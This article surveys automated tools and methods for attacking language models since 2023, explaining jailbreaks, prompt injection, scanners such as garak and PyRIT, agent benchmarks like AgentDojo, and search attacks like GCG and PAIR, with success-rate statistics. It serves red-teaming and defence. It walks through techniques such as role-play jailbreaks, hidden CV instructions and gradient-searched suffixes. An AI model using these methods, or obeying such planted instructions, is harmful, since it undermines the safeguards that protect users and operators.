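# The growth of automated tools for attacking large language models since 2023

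## What an attack on a language model is and what a tool automates

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and agents, which read email, browse the web or run code for a user. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and companies that build products on the models add their own instructions. An attack is an input designed to get past the training or the instructions. Until about 2023, people mostly wrote these inputs themselves and entered them one at a time. Software that anyone can download now automates much of that work. An early example is garak, which appeared in 2023.

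### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal how stage magicians do their tricks. A user asks how a magician makes a coin vanish, and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which an old magician teaches an apprentice the trick, and the chatbot writes out the method as dialogue. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists such role-play among the common manual techniques. Role-play sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Other jailbreaks put the request into a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

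Prompt injection makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its operator or user. Suppose an airline instructs its chatbot to discuss only flights. A passenger tells it that the earlier instructions no longer apply and asks for a poem. If the chatbot writes one, the passenger has carried out a direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the model will read instead of talking to the model. For example, a job applicant adds a line to a CV, in white text on a white page, telling any software that reads it to rank the applicant first. A recruiter who asks an AI to summarize the CV gets a glowing summary and never sees the line. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list emails, documents and code repositories as places where agents encounter such text.

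Injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Nothing reliably marks the white line in the CV as data rather than an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack that sends commands to a database through a form field.

Tools that attack language models differ from tools that use a language model to attack other computers. If a program has a model search a web server for security holes, its target is the server. A program that feeds trick questions to a customer-service chatbot targets the model, and only programs of this kind count as tools for attacking language models. In their paper on the tool *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction between criminals who misuse models for scams and attackers who target models to reach the data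 and systems behind them. The target is still a model when one language model writes jailbreaks for another, or when an email tricks an agent into running harmful code on its user's machine, since in that case the attacker gets in through the model.

### Red teaming, access and judges

A criminal and a tester can use the same input. Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its faults. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank must first specify which burglars it fears, because a team imitating cat burglars needs lockpicks and rope, while a team imitating a smooth talker who persuades a clerk to open the door needs personnel files. A threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they can reach and what counts as harm. Every tool has a built-in threat model, whether or not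 its users notice, because it can try only the attacks its developers included or made possible.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the reply. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, but others publish theirs, and attacks developed on a published model sometimes also work on a closed one.

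A judge is the rule, classifier or language model that decides whether an attack worked. A person could tell at a glance whether the magician's chatbot had revealed the trick, but a program needs another way to check. The crudest judge is a list of refusal phrases, with any reply that contains none of them counted as a success. A judge can also be a classifier trained on labelled examples or a second language model given written criteria. Of 18 testing tools that CSET examined, more than half used AI judges, and none explicitly provided for human scoring.

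The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three small open models. A check against a list of refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the 150 combinations of request and model as successes. A language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which partly explains the gap.

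### Four jobs, and who did them before 2023

An attack consists of four jobs: writing an input, sending it to the target, judging the reply, and deciding what to try next. The user of the magician's chatbot did all four in about a minute, deciding at the last step to switch from a plain question to a play. A tool may automate any or all of these jobs, and much of the difference between tools is in which ones they automate.

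Programs had been attacking simpler AI systems for years. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, can mistake a dog for a cat after small changes to the picture. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, gave testers ready-made attacks on image systems. Researchers also wrote programs that fooled text classifiers by swapping characters or words, and some of these techniques were later used in attacks on language models. But it is easy to judge whether an attack on a classifier worked, because the label is either right or wrong, while a chatbot replies in free text that someone has to read. According to Derczynski and colleagues, language models had no comparable toolkit. Testers relied on code that researchers published with their papers, or wrote their own.

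So people did the work by hand, and the best record of it is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, which recruited 324 US crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly. Each worker wrote a short plan of attack, then began sending messages. After every message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the attack two chances to succeed per turn. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The project collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from some 50 workers. Anthropic also used software to score the replies for harmlessness, but people devised every attack.

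Earlier in 2022, a team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had used a language model to find out where a chatbot went wrong, without paying people to write the questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a model the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It produced half a million distinct questions. The target chatbot, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. Most of the questions were innocuous, and they were not jailbreaks in any strict sense.

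That covered the steps of writing, sending and judging. Perez and colleagues then automated the choice of what to try next. One method put earlier questions into the attacker model's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. Another trained the attacker model further on its successful questions. A third used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each question in proportion to how offensive the reply seemed. With the strongest version of this last method, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply. However, 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the model kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Searching for more successful questions tends to reduce their variety, and a tester who wants to find all of a model's faults needs both success and variety.

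Perez and colleagues offered the method as a complement to human testers, and their comparison supports that use. In an existing collection of questions written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method, so the people and the program were evidently probing different weaknesses. The count of 18,444 depends on the classifier, which could flag harmless replies and miss offensive ones.

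### Two meanings of "attack success rate"

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), calculated either per attempt or per goal. A goal is something the attacker wants from the model, such as the secret of the vanishing coin. The per-attempt ASR is the share of attempts that succeed, and the per-goal ASR is the share of goals reached at least once. If a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 goals, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 10 goals, the ASR is 3% per attempt and 20% per goal.

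Both usages are common. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports rates per attempt for a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Research on jailbreaks more often counts goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the name is then misleading, because readers will take it to mean the share of attacks that worked. The number of attempts per goal can differ enormously. In their main example, a published comparison, one method scored 89% with 392 replies per goal, while its rival scored 31% with only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent replies will include at least one success about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

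### Why repetition matters

The same arithmetic explains why automation matters even when single attempts rarely work. Chatbots usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same input can fail now and succeed later. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All of K attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability

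1 - (1 - p)^K.

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 35 attempts is 1 - 0.98^35, or about 51%. With 100 attempts, it is 87%. When the chance per attempt, p, is small, it takes roughly 0.7 / p attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

The crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues managed at least ten conversations an hour, so 35 attempts would take one person up to three and a half hours. Attacks on newer models can succeed far less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, the company's own attacker model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If attempts at that rate were independent, an attacker would need about 1,400 of them for an even chance of success. A person making ten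 an hour would need 140 hours, while a program could make them without anyone typing.

Resending the same harmful request can be enough to get a harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without using any tricks. Their language-model judge found no harmful replies after one attempt at each request. After 100 attempts each, it found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, while an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%.

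Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for an Anthropic model from late 2025. Strong injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, with a constant 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% within ten, close to the measured figure, but 99% within a hundred, far above it.

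The main reason is probably that goals differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed on 20% of attempts for a tenth of goals and never for the rest, the average is still 2% per attempt. But after 35 attempts the attacker has reached nearly all of the easy goals and none of the others, so the ASR per goal is about 10%, instead of the 51% expected if every goal had a 2% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts success rates by assuming that the chance of success varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that it fits to a limited number of trials. For large N, the share of goals not yet reached after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(-α), where a small α means many hard goals and slow progress. From 100 attempts per goal, the paper predicted the success rate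 at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. It also found that the ranking of methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

A person or program that revises each input after reading the last refusal may also become more likely to succeed with each attempt, in which case the formula with a fixed p understates the risk. Repetition helps very little when a single attempt has almost no chance of success. VentureBeat reports that one prompt injection attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th when the model was operating a graphical desktop. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

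## How scanners and testing frameworks work

To attack a language model automatically, a program needs a supply of inputs, a connection to the model and a way to judge the replies. A scanner comes with all three, so its user mostly chooses which tests to run. A framework provides parts that testers use to build their own tests. NVIDIA's garak is mainly a scanner and Microsoft's PyRIT is mainly a framework, though by December 2026 each had taken on features of the other.

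### One test in garak, from configuration to report

The name garak is short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Derczynski and colleagues modelled the program on Nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. garak sends prompts instead of packets. Its four main parts are generators, probes, detectors and buffs.

A generator connects garak to the target. It delivers each prompt and returns the output, handling logins and dropped connections. The target may be a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial model reached over the internet, or a complete application. The attacks come from probes, not generators. Each probe is designed to cause one kind of failure and controls what garak sends and how often. A detector, garak's version of a judge, examines the replies for one kind of failure. A buff changes prompts before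 they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing or translating them, so that a probe with only a few fixed prompts can test more variations. These definitions come from garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*.

Version 0.18.0 of garak, the current release in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. They cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of training data, toxic language and misinformation, among other failures. Some involve no trickery, such as the package-hallucination probes, which check whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. A criminal could register a package under an invented name and wait for people to install it. The detector looks up each name in a public index of packages.

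The airline might use garak to test whether passengers can get forbidden text past its chatbot in encoded form. Base64, for example, turns a sentence into letters and digits that look like gibberish but that software and many language models can decode. The tester types one line that names the type of target, the model and the group of encoding probes. If the line didn't name the probes, garak would run every active probe it has.

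Next, garak starts the generator and passes the work to a harness, which manages the run. The default harness takes the probes one at a time and looks up the detectors recommended for each probe. garak's *Managing it* describes an alternative harness that combines probes and detectors without relying on those recommendations. The probe then wraps each prompt in a record called an attempt. If the tester has switched on a buff, it alters the prompt at this point, and a setting determines whether garak also sends the original. By default, the generator collects five replies to each prompt.

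In this test, the detector then checks each reply for the decoded text, which would show that the model had read the encoded passage and repeated its contents. An evaluator summarises the detector's judgements in one line for each pair of probe and detector. A line ending in 840/840 means all 840 replies passed. If any reply failed, the line reads FAIL and gives the failure rate.

NVIDIA shows the results of such a test on two older OpenAI models. A small variant of GPT-3 failed on only two kinds of encoding, while the more recent ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The small model probably did better because it could not decode most of the text. A pass is therefore weak evidence of safety when the target lacks an ability that the attack relies on.

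At the end of the run, garak produces a summary as a web page, a detailed report of every attempt, and a separate log of the attempts that succeeded. The detailed report marks each attempt as unsent, answered or judged. A tester who doubts a result can look up the exact prompt and reply.

Such checking matters because many detectors are crude. One family of jailbreaks instructs the model to play a character called DAN ("do anything now"), and the matching detector searches the reply for the character's name or similar markers. This can show that the model took on the role, but not whether it then did anything harmful. Other detectors are classifiers trained to recognise, for example, toxic language.

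The developers measure some detectors against labelled replies and rank them by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* rates an F1 above 0.6 as good and above 0.8 as excellent. A detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 would score 0.62 and count as good, although it misses half of the failures. Language models supplied some of the labels, so the measurements also depend partly on AI judgement.

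Fixed prompts become less useful as developers train their models against them. Derczynski and colleagues therefore included an attacker model in garak. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had got a model to behave badly. The attacker reads the target's last reply and writes the next message. In conversations of five exchanges, it drew toxic replies at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. Developers had already used the same conversations to make models safer, so garak can also retrain its attacker on successful attacks from its own scans.

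### How garak scores a target

The plainest figure in a garak report is the share of all replies that failed, an ASR per attempt. The developers argue in garak's *Reporting* that this understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. garak therefore also reports hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a hit, averaged over the prompts. For a prompt with n replies, of which c are hits, the estimate is

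1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no hit. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the formula in 2021 to test models that write computer code. If one of five replies is a hit, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 1 - 6/10, or 40%, and hit@5 is 100%, since any choice of all five replies includes the hit.

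Two targets with the same ASR can have very different hit@5 scores. Suppose each target receives five prompts, five times each, and fails on five of the 25 attempts, for an ASR of 20% per attempt. If it fails once on each prompt, hit@5 is 100%, and a persistent attacker can succeed with any of the prompts. If all five failures come from the same prompt, hit@5 is 20%, and the developer may have only one fault to fix.

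For samples of at least 30, garak adds a 95% confidence interval, which it computes by resampling the results many times. The interval can account for a detector's measured errors. If those errors haven't been measured, garak treats the detector as perfect, so the interval understates the real uncertainty.

garak also compares each target with a reference group of recent models. garak's *Calibration* sets out how the developers choose them: a range of sizes, no more than two models from one provider, and preferably models with published weights. For each pair of probe and detector, garak subtracts the group's average pass rate from the target's and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's results spread. The result is a Z-score. If the group passes 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a target that passes 35% of the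 time gets a Z-score of +1.5. That is much better than average, yet the target still fails on 65% of replies.

The web page converts both absolute and relative results into grades from 1, the worst, to 5. When it combines grades, it keeps the lowest, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious failure. There is also a single overall number, but garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on it instead of the full results is a security risk, "without exceptions".

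The grades fit poorly with Derczynski and colleagues' stated reasons for building garak. They considered it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently and a failure in one setting may be harmless in another. They argued that getting a model to do something is a security failure only if someone has decided the model must not do it. They meant garak to help people discover problems and decide on rules. A grade is useful for spotting an unusually weak result, but the airline cannot use it to judge whether a fault matters to its passengers.

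A newer garak feature, *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, is meant to address part of this problem by first testing how a target behaves without any adversarial technique. If a model insults people whenever a user asks, a high failure rate on insults would be little evidence that an attack works. CAS also separates the technique, such as a role-play, from the intent, such as obtaining hate speech. A tester can then try one technique on many forbidden behaviours, or many techniques on one behaviour, and see in a grid which combinations work. The feature was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

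### Conversations, converters and scorers in PyRIT

Many of garak's probes send a prompt and collect the reply without following up. Microsoft's PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI, is better suited to attacks that need several steps. Testers choose a set of prompts, an attack, converters, a target and scorers, and can swap any of these components for another.

The attack component controls the other components. One method in PyRIT, Crescendo, starts with an innocent question and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. Against the chatbot that must not reveal magicians' secrets, it might begin with the history of stage magic, go on to famous coin tricks and then ask how magicians direct an audience's attention. The script sets the strategy, and an attacker model writes each message after reading the conversation so far. Each question can therefore depend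 on the previous answer, which is impossible with a fixed list of prompts. A scorer checks each reply, and the attack ends when one achieves the objective or when the number of messages reaches a limit that the tester sets.

Converters work much like garak's buffs, but they can handle more than text. A converter can rephrase a prompt in 100 ways, turn it into a Word document or lay it over an image. Testers can also stack converters, for example to translate a prompt and then place the translation in a picture. If the model refuses the plain request but answers it in the picture, the tester learns that the model's safety training did not carry over from text to images.

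PyRIT's targets don't have to be models. To test an indirect prompt injection, PyRIT can place a document in an online storage account and then prompt an assistant to read it. It treats the storage account and the assistant as separate targets. PyRIT stores the conversations and scores in a database so that later steps can look them up.

The scorers range from simple pattern matching to AI judges. Microsoft's *pyrit.score* lists one that recognises the formats of passwords and access keys, one that sends text to a commercial content filter, and one that uses a language model to look for security flaws in computer code. Another type evaluates the whole conversation, which helps when harm builds up over many messages, as in gradual manipulation. Some scorers return true or false, while others return a number between 0 and 1, often converted from a five-point scale. Testers can set a threshold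 above which the number counts as a success.

Small differences in how tools score replies can change a success rate. By default, PyRIT's general scorers give the same score to a failed attack, a reply blocked by a filter and a reply lost to an error, though the explanation accompanying the score records the difference. garak excludes replies it cannot score from the total. If a tester sends 100 prompts, loses 50 replies to errors and gets 10 hits among the rest, the success rate would be 20% under garak's rule and 10% under PyRIT's default scores.

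PyRIT's early scorers were simple, according to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026). One detected refusals by looking for the word "Sorry". Microsoft's red team then moved to AI judges and noticed that they made mistakes, but had only anecdotal evidence of how often. The team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred exchanges across many categories of harm. Anyone can now run a scorer on these examples and compare its verdicts with the human ones. The comparison yields measures such as F1 for true-or-false scorers, and includes the average distance from the human score for numerical scorers.

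Song points out that a scorer's name does not identify the judge. The verdicts can change with the underlying language model, its instructions or its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. PyRIT therefore computes an identifier from the settings that can affect the verdicts and stores the scorer's measurements under it. When a tester runs a ready-made scenario with a scorer that someone has already measured, PyRIT shows those measurements beside the results.

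This flexibility leaves more work to the user. In *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, Microsoft engineer vsriramdas (2026) counted more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies in PyRIT, but called it a toolkit that provides building blocks and no pipeline. The post shows how to wrap it in a scanner that can block a software release. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, adds that version 1.0, from July 2026, removed older programming interfaces, so users had to adapt their scripts.

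Microsoft has since closed some of the gap, and a beginner can now run *PyRIT* much like garak. The December 2026 description of version 1.2.1 lists three ways to use the software: a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface named CoPyRIT, and the Python framework for people who want to build their own tools.

### Promptfoo and Inspect

An application may have rules that the attacks' developers don't know about, and neither a general collection of jailbreaks nor a conversational attack will test those rules. For example, an airline's chatbot might be allowed to discuss a passenger's own booking but nobody else's. Promptfoo, an open-source program that OpenAI now owns, generates tests for a particular application. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a workflow in which users generate adversarial test cases, inspect how the target behaves and use the results to improve it.

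The tester starts with a configuration file that describes what the application is for, who uses it and what it must not do. Each Promptfoo plugin covers a type of failure, such as revealing personal data, and uses a language model to write test inputs that fit the description. For the airline, an input might come from a supposed travel agent who needs another passenger's itinerary. Promptfoo can then apply "strategies" that rework the input, for example as a jailbreak or an encoded message. An AI judge compares each reply with criteria for that type of failure.

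Companies can run these tests automatically whenever they change the application. A harmless-looking edit to the chatbot's instructions, or a switch to a newer model, can bring back a vulnerability that an earlier release had fixed. Repeating the saved tests allows a fair comparison between two releases, and generating new ones may reveal other vulnerabilities. An incomplete description of the application can still leave gaps in the tests. If the tester forgets to mention that the chatbot can issue refunds, Promptfoo is unlikely to write tests about refunds.

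The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes Inspect, which leaves even more to its users. Inspect is a general framework for evaluating models, and red teaming is only one of its uses. A task in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of inputs, a solver that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer. The solver may just pass the model a question, or it may give the model tools and let it work through many steps. CSET notes that red teams must bring their own test data and write their own code for custom evaluations. This lets them test things that no scanner's developers thought of.

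Inspect provides reusable components, including a common way to reach models from many companies. Even its simple scorers handle awkward details. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, one that compares the model's answer with the correct one can ignore currency signs and commas in numbers but keeps the percent sign, because the meaning of "60%" is ambiguous.

In Inspect, "scanner" has another meaning: a program that searches the record of an evaluation for something specific. In an example from UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5 performs a search task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then checks the record for refusals and for signs that GPT-5 knew it was being tested. If GPT-5 refused because it suspected a test, the refusal would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

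### From chat replies to agents

A judge can usually tell from a chatbot's reply whether an attack worked. But an agent may send a file to a stranger and then write a polite, accurate reply, so a tester also has to check the agent's actions. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, led by Edoardo Debenedetti, built AgentDojo for this purpose in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, and plants hostile instructions in the data the tools return.

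In one kind of banking test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that is stored in a file. The agent uses a tool to open the file and finds the bill, along with a planted instruction to send money to somebody else. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated account to see whether the agent paid the bill and, separately, whether it made the attacker's transfer. An AI judge would be risky here because it might follow the planted instruction itself.

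AgentDojo's first version had 97 user tasks. Within each setting, it combined every user task with every attacker goal. Banking, for example, had 16 tasks and nine goals, which made 144 tests, and the four settings together made 629. AgentDojo measures how often the agent completes its tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. All three measures are necessary because an agent that refused to open any file would be safe from planted instructions but useless. Researchers can add tasks, attacks and defences, because a fixed set of published tests loses value once developers know it.

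Other tools have also expanded to cover agents. garak now has probes for agents as well as for images and sound. Microsoft has extended its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service that incorporates PyRIT, from testing models to testing complete agent systems. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* presents two more open-source tools, meant to build safety into agent development. In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tested how well PyRIT prepares, carries out and reports attacks on agents, because it considers traditional AI security testing no longer enough for them.

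Agents also depend on ordinary software, and attackers can exploit flaws in it even if the model behaves perfectly. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged that garak did not cover problems such as poor access controls and needed to be used with other security tools. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source program from the Chinese company Tencent, combines several kinds of check. It identifies the AI software running on a server and compares the version with a list of known flaws. It also examines MCP servers, programs that connect models to outside tools and data, for malicious or careless code, and runs jailbreak tests on models. Only the jailbreak tests attack a language model directly, but a company that runs its own agent needs to know about all of these faults.

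### The threat model inside each tool

The tools differ mainly in how much they set in advance. Of the 23 AI red-teaming resources CSET examined, 18 could run tests on a target, and the other five only assisted testers, for example by generating prompts. CSET found the resources through contacts among red teamers, so the counts don't describe the whole field. The survey's text is undated, but it cites OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 and was online by June 2026.

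CSET places the 18 testing tools on a range from benchmarks to harnesses. (CSET uses "harness" to mean a whole framework, whereas garak uses it for one of its parts.) A benchmark runs a prepared set of inputs. It is convenient, but it cannot follow up on an interesting reply, and it becomes outdated unless someone keeps adding attacks. CSET found that many tools had no active developer. Users can adapt a harness such as Inspect to almost any question, but they need to be able to write code and assemble data.

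CSET uses garak as its example of a benchmark and describes the tool's threat model as centred on prompt injection. This fits the fixed prompts at garak's core, but the current release also has adaptive probes and covers many failures besides injection. PyRIT's new command-line scanner similarly moves it towards the convenient end of the range. The range is still useful for comparing ways of working, though a single tool may now occupy several places on it.

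A tool that suits one kind of security test may be inadequate for another, or even interfere with it. CSET compares this to testing a bank's security, where a tester who hopes to charm an employee into opening the vault will do worse if the employee notices a set of lockpicks. CSET also gives the example of an assistant with access to a company's email. A tool that sends the assistant malicious emails can reveal whether an outsider could steal confidential data, but it will not fully represent the risk that the assistant destroys part of the company's systems by itself while a well-meaning employee is using it. The two cases involve different people, harms and evidence of failure.

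Such mismatches are a strong reason to choose the threat model before the tool, and they can arise with frameworks too. PyRIT and Inspect can represent many kinds of attacker, but a team without programmers may be limited to what the frameworks' developers have already built. The interface therefore affects what a team can test. Graphical programs suit small tests and people without technical training, command-line programs handle large runs, and software libraries let people who can program build almost any test.

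CSET is also concerned about the results testers see after a run. Testers can check individual replies in a full log, but a long run produces more than anyone can read. A success rate is easy to compare across models, but it hides the variation between replies and includes the judge's mistakes.

CSET's survey found no explicit infrastructure for human scoring in any of the tools, yet PyRIT had a component for it. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Scoring* shows how a person could review and score stored prompts or replies where automated scoring was insufficient. That review took place after the attack, which may be why CSET did not count it as part of the testing process. Microsoft later marked a version of this component with its own web interface as obsolete, and *Human in the Loop Scoring with Gradio* directs users to CoPyRIT instead.

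CSET also found no discussion of the reliability of AI judges in the tools' documentation. PyRIT now displays reliability measurements for the scorers that its developers have checked, and garak publishes similar figures for its detectors. Testers who write their own criteria still have to measure how well their judge applies them.

The table groups the tools by the work they leave to the tester.

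| Category and example | What it tests | Who supplies the attacks | Who or what judges | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (garak) | A model or application, against known types of attack | The tool's developers and contributors | Mostly keyword rules and classifiers | Typing commands and reading reports |
| Attack framework (PyRIT) | Models and applications, including long conversations | The tool's library, the tester and attacker models | Patterns, filters, AI judges or people | Little for the scanner and graphical interface; Python for custom attacks |
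| Application test generator (Promptfoo) | One application, often again at each release | A language model working from the tester's description | Mostly AI judges | Editing a configuration file and knowing the application's rules |
| General evaluation framework (Inspect) | Whatever the tester specifies | The tester | A scorer that the tester chooses or writes | Python and experience in designing tests |
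| Agent test environment (AgentDojo) | Agents that read untrusted data through tools | The benchmark's developers, or researchers who add their own | Code that checks the simulated environment | Python and some knowledge of agents |
| Infrastructure scanner (AI-Infra-Guard) | The software around a model, and the model itself | Lists of known flaws and collections of jailbreaks | Version checks and AI models | Installing the program and understanding security reports |
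| Assisting tool (five in CSET's survey) | Nothing directly; it helps testers prepare | The tool together with the tester | The tester, or another tool | Running the test by other means |

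## How programs search for new attacks

Since 2023, researchers have published programs that look for new attacks instead of sending a fixed list of prompts, usually along with the code. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the task in one line. For a harmful goal G, the program must find an input P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where LLM(P) is the target's reply to P. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the program needs a way to tell which are worth trying. One family of methods gets this guidance from the target's weights. Another gets it from a second language model that reads the target's replies.

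### Searching with the target's weights

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a string of 20 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It then changes the string one token at a time to make the target model more likely to comply. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

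To improve a string step by step, the program needs a score that shows whether one failed string came closer than another. A judge's verdict gives little guidance here, because nearly every early attempt ends in a plain refusal. Zou and colleagues instead chose an opening for the reply, one in which the target agrees to the request, and measured how likely the target was to produce it. If x is the whole input and y₁, …, y_H are the tokens of the chosen opening, the objective is the negative log-probability

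L(x) = -log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = -Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

GCG tries to make L as small as possible. If the target has a 1% chance of producing the opening, L is about 4.6. At 50% it is about 0.7, and at 100% it is 0.

For the chatbot that must not reveal magicians' secrets, the chosen opening would have the chatbot agree to explain the vanishing coin. The program doesn't specify the explanation, because Zou and colleagues relied on the tendency of a model that has begun to agree to go on to answer. Specifying a full answer would have made the search harder, since many answers would do, and would have tied the string to a single request. But the opening has to repeat the request, or the search might find a string that makes the model agree to something else.

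An attack on an image classifier can shift every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but a token can only be replaced with another token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of 20 allows about 640,000 single swaps, and testing them all would mean running the model 640,000 times to choose one change. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of how each swap would affect L. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist 256 tokens for each position, picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, computes the true L for each and keeps the best. It repeats this 500 times, for a total of 256,000 trials.

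An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used gradients but chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there. Zou and colleagues used each method to search for a single string that would work with many requests, by adding up L over 25 of them. The difference between the methods had a large effect against Meta's Llama 2-7B, where GCG's string succeeded on 84% of 100 other requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%. Against Vicuna-7B, a less guarded open model, both reached 98%.

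The strings also worked on closed models, whose weights the researchers had never seen. One string, developed on four open models, succeeded on 47.4% of 388 new requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% of those to GPT-4. Without any string, GPT-4 complied with 8.0%. When Zou and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of several strings worked, the rates rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 2 was only 2.1%. The rates for OpenAI's models may be high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output. A longer search didn't always help, because the string could become too specialised to the open models and transfer less well.

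### Searching with a second language model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method that needs only the target model's replies. An attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so only the attacker has a record of the earlier failures.

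PAIR runs several of these exchanges, called streams, in parallel. Chao and colleagues found that starting many streams worked better than refining one idea at length, and mostly used 30 streams of up to three rounds, for a limit of 90 queries per goal. On a set of 100 goals, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, averaging 10.0 queries per success, and on 48% against GPT-4, averaging 23.7. These averages exclude queries on goals where it failed. GCG, by comparison, used about 256,000 queries per goal. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of the goals against Llama 2-7B and none against Claude 2.

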